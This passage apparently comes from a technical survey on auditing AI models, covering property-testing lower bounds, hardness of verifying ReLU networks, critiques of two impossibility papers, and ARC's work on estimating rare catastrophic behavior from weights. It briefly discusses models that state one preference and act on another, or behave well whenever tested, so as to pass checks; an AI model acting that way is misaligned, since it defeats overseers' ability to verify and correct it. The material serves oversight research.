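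The experiments were small. In a grid world with a goal, plain cells and water, two questions about preferences were enough to certify any rational robot. In a driving simulator, the tester had to infer a simulated person's weights from up to 100 of that person's answers. The best exams classified every test robot correctly, and one had only six questions. A pilot with real human answers produced an exam that was 72% accurate.

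A second theorem shows that two queries are enough to test the robot across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward. But for each query, the tester must build a special environment and obtain the robot's entire optimal policy for it. If the tester can see only the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts partly at random might choose differently next time.

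These exams are short because the assumptions reduce a whole policy to k numbers. The linearity test rejects functions that are far from linear, but the exams assume rationality and shared features without testing for them. They also rely on the robot's answers being truthful, so a robot that states one set of preferences and acts on another can pass.

Later work has mostly dropped these assumptions and returned to examining behavior. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) discusses the exam but checks its own robot by measuring how far its path strays from a human demonstration. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe what people want as a large population of separate requirements, and test whether a model that meets its training requirements also meets new ones drawn at random. Their method assumes nothing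 about the model's structure, but it needs more data. With their simplest method, estimating the gap between performance on training requirements and on new ones to within 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, with 95% confidence, takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples.

### Large networks are not known to be tidy

Nobody has shown that a large language model is close to any class of functions that is relevant to safety and can be tested with few queries. A test for the wrong class is useless, since a language model that fails a linearity test may still be safe. Passing a test may not show that a model is safe either, because the linearity test accepts every linear function, including incorrect ones, and a consistently harmful policy can pass any consistency test.

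Some researchers have looked for suitable classes of functions to test a model against. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a test of whether a language model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that people can analyze. Someone still has to supply an automaton that behaves as the model should. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, test small neural networks by reading a sample of their weights. Deciding exactly whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, so no efficient method is believed to exist, but their tester reads a number of weights that does not grow with the network. Its guarantee is weak, because acceptance means only that changing a small share of the weights would make the network output 0 on almost all inputs. The unchanged network may do something else.

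A network that learned a simple rule would probably still follow it imperfectly, and an ordinary tester is allowed to reject a function that is only close to having the property. A tester that must accept such functions can need many more queries. According to *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (2025), testers that choose all their queries in advance need about k^(3/2) queries to recognize exact k-juntas, but roughly 2^√k if they must also accept near-juntas.

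Many testers also rely on inputs that make no sense to a person. The linearity test queries x + y, but the sum of two contracts is not a contract. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a medical study, in which researchers can test any patient but can't ask whether the patient would still be ill at a different height. The paper therefore allows queries only on inputs drawn from the real distribution. Some properties remain testable under this rule, such as whether a function on a line equals 1 on at most d separate intervals. The tester compares the labels of nearby points, and the number of labels it needs does not depend on d, but it grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 160,000 at ε = 5%.

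The most serious difficulty is that a policy within ε of perfect can still fail often. If ε is 1%, it may fail on 10,000 of the million answers in the running example, and a smaller ε requires more queries. The choice of distribution can make this much worse. Nearly all of the 10^470 possible 100-token prompts are gibberish, so if the tester weights every prompt equally, a policy could misbehave on every prompt that anyone will ever write and still count as almost perfect. Measuring distance over realistic prompts avoids this, but Goldreich and colleagues show that the graph properties they study become untestable when the tester must handle an arbitrary distribution.

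For linear functions, self-correction removes the remaining failures by recovering the right value at every input. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, uses it to evaluate models that may have seen the test questions during training. Talwar assumes nothing about the model, only that the task's correct answers follow a rule that allows self-correction. Some mathematical functions have such a rule, but no one knows of one for a lawyer's judgments. If someone found one, and 180 of the 10,000 judgments behind an answer were enough to test it, the check would cost $1,800 instead of $100,000.

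## Properties that cannot be tested cheaply

The linearity test takes 180 queries however many variables a function has, but for many other properties, the number of queries must grow with the number of variables. To prove this for a given property, researchers have to rule out every possible tester that uses fewer queries. They usually do this by analyzing how a fixed tester performs on a random input, or by showing that a tester that used so few queries would let two people answer a question with less communication than it requires.

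### A random input against a fixed tester

Testers choose their queries at random, which makes it hard to prove that all of them fail. Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977, makes this easier by reducing the problem to deterministic testers. A randomized tester can toss all its coins before it starts and then follow a fixed procedure, so it amounts to a random choice among deterministic testers. If it is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input, it is also right with probability at least 2/3 on inputs drawn from any distribution. At least one of the deterministic testers must then be right at least that often on the same distribution. To rule out every randomized tester with q queries, it is therefore enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic tester with q queries is right less than 2/3 of the time. The proof that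 detecting a failure rate of ε takes about 1/ε runs uses this method, with a randomly chosen set of bad inputs hidden from the tester.

The method can give very strong bounds. An example is the property of being a polynomial of degree below 50, for functions whose inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic modulo 101. Exactly one such polynomial passes through any 50 points with different inputs, so the values of a random polynomial at any 50 inputs are independent random numbers. The same is true of a completely random function, but that function almost certainly differs from every such polynomial on more than 30% of inputs.

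Now a coin toss decides which of the two the tester gets. In either case, the answers to the first 50 queries are just random numbers, so a tester that stops there is correct about half the time. Every tester therefore needs at least 51 of the 101 possible queries. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, credit the computer scientist Madhu Sudan with this kind of example.

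### Turning a tester into a conversation

The other method comes from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people, Alice and Bob, must exchange to answer a question when each holds part of the information needed. Both have unlimited computing power and see the same coin tosses. In the disjointness problem, each holds a set of numbers between 1 and n, and they must determine whether the sets have an element in common. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that this takes a number of bits proportional to n, even if Alice and Bob know that their sets have at most one element in common.

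*Property Testing Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity* (Blais, Brody and Matulef, 2012) turned lower bounds on communication into lower bounds for property testers. Roughgarden notes that although property testing has no communicating parties, it can be useful to invent two, Alice and Bob, so that known results about communication apply.

Their main example is the k-parity, a function that adds up exactly k of its n input bits modulo 2. Let k be even, and give Alice a set A and Bob a set B, each with k/2 + 1 elements and with at most one element in common. Deciding whether these sets are disjoint still takes on the order of min(k, n − k) bits, because Alice and Bob could turn a smaller disjointness problem into this one by padding their sets with elements from separate reserves. The proof then has four steps:

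1. Alice forms the function f that adds up the input bits whose positions are in A, and Bob forms g in the same way from B. Let h = f + g. If the sets are disjoint, h adds up k + 2 bits. If they share an element, that bit appears twice and cancels, which leaves k bits.
2. Suppose h has k + 2 variables, and let p be any k-parity. Then p ignores at least one of h's variables. Flipping that variable changes h but not p, so the two functions agree on exactly one of the two inputs. Pairing up all inputs this way shows that h and p differ on exactly half of them. So h is either a k-parity or 1/2-far from every k-parity.
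3. A tester for k-parities can therefore tell whether the sets are disjoint. Neither person knows h, but for each query x, Alice sends f(x), Bob sends g(x), and both add the two bits to get h(x). Because they see the same coin tosses and the same answers, both can work out the next query, even if it depends on earlier answers.
4. If the tester makes q queries, Alice and Bob exchange 2q bits. Since disjointness takes on the order of min(k, n − k) bits, so does 2q, and therefore q.

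For example, let k be 4, A be {1, 2, 5} and B be {3, 5, 8}. Bit 5 cancels, so h adds up bits 1, 2, 3 and 8. For the query 10101001, Alice sends 1 + 0 + 1 = 0 and Bob sends 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so h(x) is 1. If Bob's set were {3, 6, 8}, h would have six variables.

A tester thus needs on the order of k queries when k is at most half of n. Finding out whether a function adds up some of its bits takes few queries, but finding out whether it adds up exactly k of them takes more as k grows. This bound is nearly the best possible, since *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (Bshouty, 2020) gives a tester that uses on the order of k log k + 1/ε queries.

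The second step uses only that p ignores one of h's variables, so it works for any function of at most k variables. Testing whether a lending model uses at most k of its fields therefore also takes on the order of k queries. These bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of queries grows with k but not how many a particular audit would need.

Many models return real numbers, which can carry far more information than single bits. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* that the number of queries needed still depends on k. They measure the distance between two functions by the average size of the difference between their outputs on inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Testing whether a function is a weighted sum of at most k variables, or depends on at most k variables in any way, takes at least on the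 order of max(k, 1/ε) queries. For polynomials of degree at most d with at most k terms, the bound is on the order of max(d, k, 1/ε).

These bounds hold even if the tester is adaptive and every answer is exact. Arora and colleagues' testers come close to the bound for weighted sums, but not for polynomials. For polynomials, they use roughly d⁵ + d²/ε + dk³ queries and need answers with an error below 1/2^(2^n). With ten variables, the answers must be accurate to more than 300 decimal places.

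### Short rules that need long checks

Ben-Sasson and colleagues found properties that are hard to test even though three bits are enough to expose any violation. Each property consists of the n-bit strings that satisfy a fixed list of rules, where each rule concerns at most three bits and the number of rules is proportional to n. A program that reads the whole string can check every rule in time proportional to n. But for some lists, every tester needs a number of queries proportional to n, even if it chooses them adaptively and may err in both directions. If each rule concerns only two bits, on the order of √n queries are always enough.

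The proof starts from random rules, each requiring that a few randomly chosen bits add up to 0 modulo 2. Following Yao's principle, Ben-Sasson and colleagues draw a random string that breaks exactly one rule, itself chosen at random. They prove that such a string is far from every string that satisfies all the rules, so a tester has to reject it. As with the list of numbers whose two halves were swapped, the error would take many changes to repair but shows up in only one place.

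A tester that checks rules at random would have to check a large share of them to find the broken one. It could try to save queries by adding several rules into one, since bits that appear in two of them cancel and a single broken rule makes the sum come out wrong. Freivalds' check saves work in a similar way by testing a random combination of matrix entries. But sums of many random rules still involve many bits, because too few of them cancel, so a tester with few queries covers only a small share of the rules. Ben-Sasson and colleagues extend the result to rules of three bits.

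In the running example, suppose that the 10,000 judgments behind an answer must satisfy about 10,000 consistency rules. Each rule relates three yes-or-no judgments, so checking one costs $30. For the worst lists of rules, an overseer working alone can't reliably tell a consistent answer from a badly inconsistent one without paying a fixed fraction of the full $100,000, although anyone who already knew of a broken rule could prove the inconsistency for $30.

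### When the input distribution is unknown

An auditor may have only a record of past decisions and no way to choose new inputs. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, study testers that receive random inputs with the function's outputs and must work for any input distribution. They compare the number of examples needed for testing with the number needed to learn the function. For a fixed ε, the number needed for learning is proportional to the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

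One class that Blais and colleagues study is the halfspaces, functions that approve an applicant if a weighted sum of n fields reaches a threshold. This class has VC dimension n + 1. They prove that testing for it takes at least on the order of n/log n examples, only a logarithmic factor fewer than learning takes. They prove a similar bound of k/log k for decision trees of size k on real-valued inputs.

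If few enough different inputs can occur, any labeling of them fits some function in the class. If many more can occur, random labels are far from every function in the class. A tester would therefore have to distinguish a small set of possible inputs from a large one by sampling, and earlier work had shown that this takes nearly as many samples as the set has members.

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* that testing for halfspaces takes on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as learning them, which now rules out even the logarithmic saving. With n = 1,000 fields and ε = 5%, this is about 20,000 examples, up to a constant factor.

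ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the stronger of the researchers' two proofs after several rounds in which they corrected its errors. Each example in that proof consists of n random bits x, a whole number written in binary, and a label b that is +1 or −1. In the good case, the number is a·x rounded down, plus b, where a is a secret list of n weights. Anyone who knows a can recover the label by subtracting a·x from the number and taking the sign of the result, so the labels follow a halfspace. In the bad case, a separate random sign is added in place of b, so the number has no information about the label. With far fewer than n examples, there are more unknown weights than equations, and some other list of weights almost always fits the bad data equally well.

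This proof hides the secret in the distribution of the inputs. The cost of testing halfspaces changes greatly if the tester knows the distribution or can choose the inputs:

| Access | Distribution of inputs | Cost of testing halfspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen queries | Known to be Gaussian | Depends only on ε |
| Random examples | Known to be Gaussian | About √n |
| Chosen queries | Unknown | About n |
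| Random examples | Unknown | About n/ε, the same as learning |

Blais and colleagues show that testing juntas and monotone functions from random examples takes substantially fewer examples than learning them, though the number can still be large. When the tester can choose its queries, testing monotonicity takes about √n queries if all inputs are equally likely, and a number exponential in n if the distribution is unknown. Checking whether all inputs are equally likely also takes exponentially many samples.

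*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the tester may abstain. The tester must reach a verdict if the inputs follow the distribution it was designed for. Otherwise it may decline to answer, but it must not give a wrong answer. Abstaining helps a lot with conjunctions, which are rules like approving an applicant only if every condition on a list holds. Without any assumption about the distribution, testing them takes on the order of n^(1/3) queries, while a tester that may abstain needs only about 1/ε. For halfspaces, abstaining reduces the number of queries from about n to about n^(2/3). It helps much less with monotonicity, where testers that choose all their queries in advance still need at least 2^(cn^(1/4)) queries, for some constant c.

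### The cost of forgiving small deviations

A tolerant tester, unlike an ordinary one, must accept every function within distance ε₁ of the property. It must also reject every function at distance ε₂ or more. This is essentially the same as estimating how far a function is from the property.

A test can often tolerate a few faults without extra queries. If a function differs from a linear one on 0.1% of inputs, the 63 queries of the shorter linearity test have at most a 6.3% chance of hitting a fault, so the function usually passes. Tolerating faults on 1% of inputs while still rejecting functions that are 5%-far takes more queries, but 300 are enough. An auditor can use them to run 100 triples and reject the function if eight or more triples fail. The probability of wrongly rejecting a function is then below 5%, as is the probability of wrongly accepting one.

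A tolerant junta tester that chooses all its queries in advance needs roughly 2^√k of them. Chen, De and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*, even for testers that only have to distinguish functions within 10% of a k-junta from those that are 20%-far. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) gives a tester that nearly matches this bound. Quadrupling k multiplies the number of queries by about eight for ordinary testing, but roughly squares it for tolerant testing.

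In the hard examples, a secret set of control variables determines which of many small functions applies to the remaining variables. To tell good functions from bad ones, a tester has to query two inputs that agree on every control variable but differ on many of the others. The tester doesn't know which variables are the control variables, so if it picks two inputs that differ in many places, they almost always differ in a control variable too. A similar construction shows that tolerant testing of monotonicity takes at least 2^(cn^(1/4)) queries if the tester chooses them in advance.

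The number of queries may be exponential partly because the tester has to choose them in advance. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) reports that the best known adaptive tester uses about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, but nobody has proved that an adaptive tester needs that many. For telling functions within 1% of a k-junta from those at least 49% away, no known lower bound grows faster than every polynomial in k. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (2023) gives a lower bound of k^(c log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))), but this exceeds every polynomial only if the gap between the two distances, ε₁ and ε₂, shrinks as k grows.

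Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications*, prove an even larger difference for a property designed for the purpose. An ordinary tester needs a constant number of queries, whatever the input length n, while a tolerant one needs almost n. Each input consists of a string that is hard to test and a proof that makes it easy to check. An ordinary tester can rely on the proof. A tolerant tester must also accept inputs whose proof is ruined, because the proof is only a small part of the input, so it has to test the hard string directly. For graphs with many edges, by contrast, every property that can be tested with a constant number of queries also has a tolerant tester that uses a constant number.

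### What carries over to AI policies

Many rules an auditor might want to check are short, such as "the model uses at most k fields" or "a higher income never lowers the score." These bounds show that even a short rule can take many queries to check, and that the number can depend on the form of the output. For a lending policy with n fields that only approves or refuses, testing monotonicity takes about √n queries. Blais, Brody and Matulef show that it takes on the order of n queries if the policy instead gives a score with at least √n possible values. With 100 fields, a score from 1 to 10 is enough. An auditor who wants to allow a few harmless exceptions needs a tolerant test, which may also take far more queries.

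A lower bound shows that every tester with too few queries fails on some function. The functions in these proofs are parities, random codes and secret tables, which a trained model may not resemble, so the bounds don't prove that a particular model is hard to audit. A bound on the order of k also doesn't rule out a practical test if k is ten.

The bounds also assume black-box access. Someone who can read a parity function's code can count its variables without making any queries, although some questions about large networks remain hard even with access to the code.

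Finally, the tester has no help, which can greatly increase the number of queries it needs. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues construct properties for which every tester needs a number of queries proportional to the input length n. Given a written proof only slightly longer than the input, a verifier needs to read only a constant number of bits from the input and proof combined. If the input is far from having the property, the verifier accepts with only small probability, whatever proof it is given.

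For k-parities, the proof can be a list of the k variables. The overseer checks that the list has k variables and compares the model's output with their parity on 60 random inputs. If the model is 5%-far from every k-parity, any list passes with probability at most 4.6%. With a million variables and k = 10,000, an overseer needs on the order of 10,000 queries without a list but only 60 with one, even if the model's owner, who supplies it, is untrusted.

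## Predicting behavior from the weights without running the model

The lower bounds for property testing apply to an overseer who sees only outputs. A developer can also read the weights, which, together with the prompt and the random seed, determine everything the model does. But it is hard to predict the model's behavior from the weights with less computation than running it many times.

### What no general method can do

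In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can read the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether its behavior has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do. If a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a harmful answer, it could also tell whether any program P ever stops. It would only need to check a second program, Q, that runs P silently and then prints a harmful answer, because Q prints that answer exactly when P stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will stop.

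Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. But a language model that reads a limited number of tokens and calculates with limited precision has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all, though doing so would take too long.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, rules out a universal shortcut for predicting what programs will do. It states that, for any reasonable number of steps t, some problems can be solved in t steps but not in far fewer. The proof resembles Turing's for the halting problem. If a predictor could report any program's output well before the program finished, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and outputs the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Particular programs can still have shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at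 a time takes n steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the result at once.

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given ranges makes such a network violate a linear condition, such as keeping its output below 0.5. The problem is hard because ReLUs can perform logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, and finding an input that makes it output 1 means finding values that make the formula true.

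When each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300 on-off patterns. Exact solvers rule out many patterns at once and can handle networks of moderate size, though their running time is exponential in the worst case.

### Two claims that nobody can verify alignment

Two recent papers use results like these to argue that verifying advanced AI systems is impossible. What their theorems show depends on which networks and inputs they cover and how many errors they allow.

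In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) constructs a policy from a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables. The policy acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest, so it is perfectly safe only if all 2^m inputs make the formula true. Deciding whether they all do is coNP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

If even one input makes the formula false, the policy fails on at least a share 2^−m of inputs. Yao's proof applies to error tolerances below 2^−m, which allow no errors at all. This threshold shrinks as m grows, and from m = 30 on it is below one in a billion, so the theorem no longer applies to a tolerance of one in a billion. Yao wrongly concludes that this tolerance is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. By the rule of three, about 3 billion random runs then distinguish a perfect policy from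 one that fails more than once in a billion inputs, however large m is. That takes a lot of compute, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the system's complexity.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system will seek out unusual situations, so its inputs won't be random. This is a good reason to worry about every input. But the hardness proof also assumes a worst-case policy, one built around a difficult formula, and Yao doesn't show that training produces such policies.

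Yao also claims to prove that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. The proof is mistaken. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can push any safe network below the required safety margin, but also that the margin varies continuously with the weights. If it does, a network well above the requirement stays above it under small changes. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met a hazard limit of 1%.

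*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a trilemma. No verification procedure can be all three of sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time is polynomial in the size of the network). A procedure can have any two of these properties. For example, one that certifies everything is complete and tractable, while an exact solver is sound and complete but can be very slow.

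Agarwal uses the NP-completeness result to show that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, assuming P and NP differ. This holds for a verifier that must be right about every network on every input, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify.

The argument that a sound and tractable verifier must reject some aligned systems is weaker. A tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one behave identically on the whole set. In Agarwal's example, a system has one parameter θ, outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no inputs in that range can't distinguish the two systems.

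But under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, including its parameters, so it could read θ and compare it with 0.05. The proof counts only queries, so it applies only to black-box verifiers. Agarwal also claims that this barrier would remain even if P equaled NP. It would not remain for a verifier that can read the weights of a ReLU network, because if P equaled NP, that verifier could check any linear condition exactly in polynomial time.

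Agarwal illustrates the trilemma with a trained network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units. The verifier uses interval bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for each unit, layer by layer. It proved the safety condition for 49% of the intended input region but was inconclusive on 64% or more. Such ranges are often too wide because they ignore how units depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0.5 and 1, then 2x lies between 1 and 2, and −x lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding these ranges puts 2x − x between 0 and 1.5, although it equals x and so lies between 0.5 and 1. The experiment shows a weakness of this method but doesn't show that verification is impossible. With two inputs, 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and an exact solver could check every one.

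Neither paper rules out estimating how a given network behaves on average, to within a small error, from its weights.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, is trying to develop ways to estimate a model's behavior from its weights without running it. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of its output over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe, which a developer could train the model to reduce. Estimating this average by sampling is very slow if catastrophes are rare.

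The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while finding one catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10^18.

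With a million samples per condition, each condition occurs only about once, so the estimate is rough. Using 100 million samples per condition would reduce the typical error to about 17%. Wrongly assuming that the conditions are independent could cause a far larger error. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

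ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns networks that take a context c and an input x, both bit strings, and return a number. The task is to estimate the average output over all x for a given c. ARC conjectures that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, some explanation π lets G meet three conditions at every tolerance ε > 0. The explanation π can be at most a constant times as long as θ.

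1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time one run of the network takes.
2. The squared error of G(θ, π, c, ε), averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output over x.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the performance of sampling, since averaging 1/ε² random runs takes this much time and has this expected error.

G needs an explanation π because it may not have time to find the relevant structure itself. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but only ten affect its output, and it returns 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations, or 49%. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If π identifies the ten bits that matter, G can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, G would run half the combinations and use 50% as the average for the rest. Its expected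 squared error would be about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC therefore conjectures only that G can match sampling in every case, and hopes that it will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

The context c prevents G from copying the answer out of π. Without c, π could contain the average output, but with enough possible contexts, π is too short to list all the answers.

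The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not defined "mechanistic," although the whole conjecture depends on it. Without that condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle without explaining anything. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that a mechanistic estimator may still examine randomly chosen inputs. The restriction is meant for models that behave well whenever someone tests them, since any method that generalizes from test results would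 be wrong about such models.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore also conjectures that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant factor longer than training. The explaining algorithm would use the same random seed, so it could follow every step of training. For example, if explaining a model took as much computation as training it, the total computation would double.

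### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC researchers have shown that a mechanistic method can beat sampling for one simple kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Each layer has n units, the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate its average output.

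Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. Instead, it calculates how the distribution of the units' values changes from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K:

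1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants exactly. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Cumulants of order k are multiplied by k copies of W.
3. At each activation function, such as the ReLU, write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian variables. A formula then gives the new cumulants as an infinite sum, of which the method keeps only the most important terms.
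4. Repeat this for every layer, and report the means at the output.

Suppose a tiny network has two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes a = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) and b = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂), and its output is ReLU(a − b). Before the first ReLUs, both sums have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After them, a and b each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so a − b has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If a − b were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is off because a − b isn't Gaussian. For example, a and b are both 0 a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

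The approximation is much better in wide networks, where each unit adds up many small contributions and its total is nearly Gaussian. Covariances between different units are about 1/√n, so the terms the method drops shrink quickly as the network gets wider. But a unit's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues handle this by also expanding powers of the activation function, which gives more accurate statistics for individual units. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. These corrections make the mean squared error fall as 1/n^K, whereas without them it doesn't fall as the network gets wider.

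One run of such a network takes about n² steps, so sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes on the order of n/ε² steps, fewer by a factor of n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it applies only if ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². At a width of 256, that is roughly the accuracy sampling reaches with 65,000 runs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this advantage for rough estimates. It also doesn't cover arbitrarily high accuracy at a fixed width.

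Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. These figures are based on arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized it for the hardware.

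The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs in the four-layer network with thresholds that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of a rare event. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30% of the true value. Sampling would need more than 6 million runs to be that accurate. The method outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

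ARC had earlier studied low probability estimation in more complex models. According to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling in those models too.

Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer could also train a network to lower them. This could make a catastrophe less likely before it has ever happened, even one so rare that ordinary training might never encounter it. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

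### Deeper and trained networks

The method gets less accurate as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, it did worse than sampling when K was 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. If this is right, a deeper network has to be wider for the method to stay accurate.

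In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better methods, with $100,000 in prizes. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid it. AIcrowd ranks entries by their error, with a bonus for using less than the allowed computation.

So far, the evidence from deep networks favors sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey done with help from a language model, found that many of the strongest published entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. A new version of cumulant propagation cut the error of the K = 3 method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of the spaced inputs. One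 leading entry reduced the error of sampling by 17.6% by using cumulants from the first nine layers to correct the result.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units and set the deadline for October 17, 2026. This makes the ratio of depth to width 1/64, the same as in the four-layer tests by Wu and colleagues. If their conjecture is right, cumulants should do better at this ratio.

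Trained networks are even harder. In a random network, the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian matter most, but training can make particular higher-order ones important. ARC hopes an explanation could list which of these to track and be updated after every training step. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. An explanation could hold the necessary statistics, but ARC hadn't found an efficient general method for combining them.

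The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far this is from language models. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers compared their estimates of each network's accuracy with those from random sampling:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
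|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Above 99.99% | Much less computation than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No method that matches sampling |

For two numbers, the task is to find the smaller one. The 10-parameter network produces two output scores, and within each of a few regions, the difference between them is a linear function of the two numbers. In all but two regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In those two, the network weighs the numbers almost equally, to within about one part in 2^11, so it errs only when they are nearly the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

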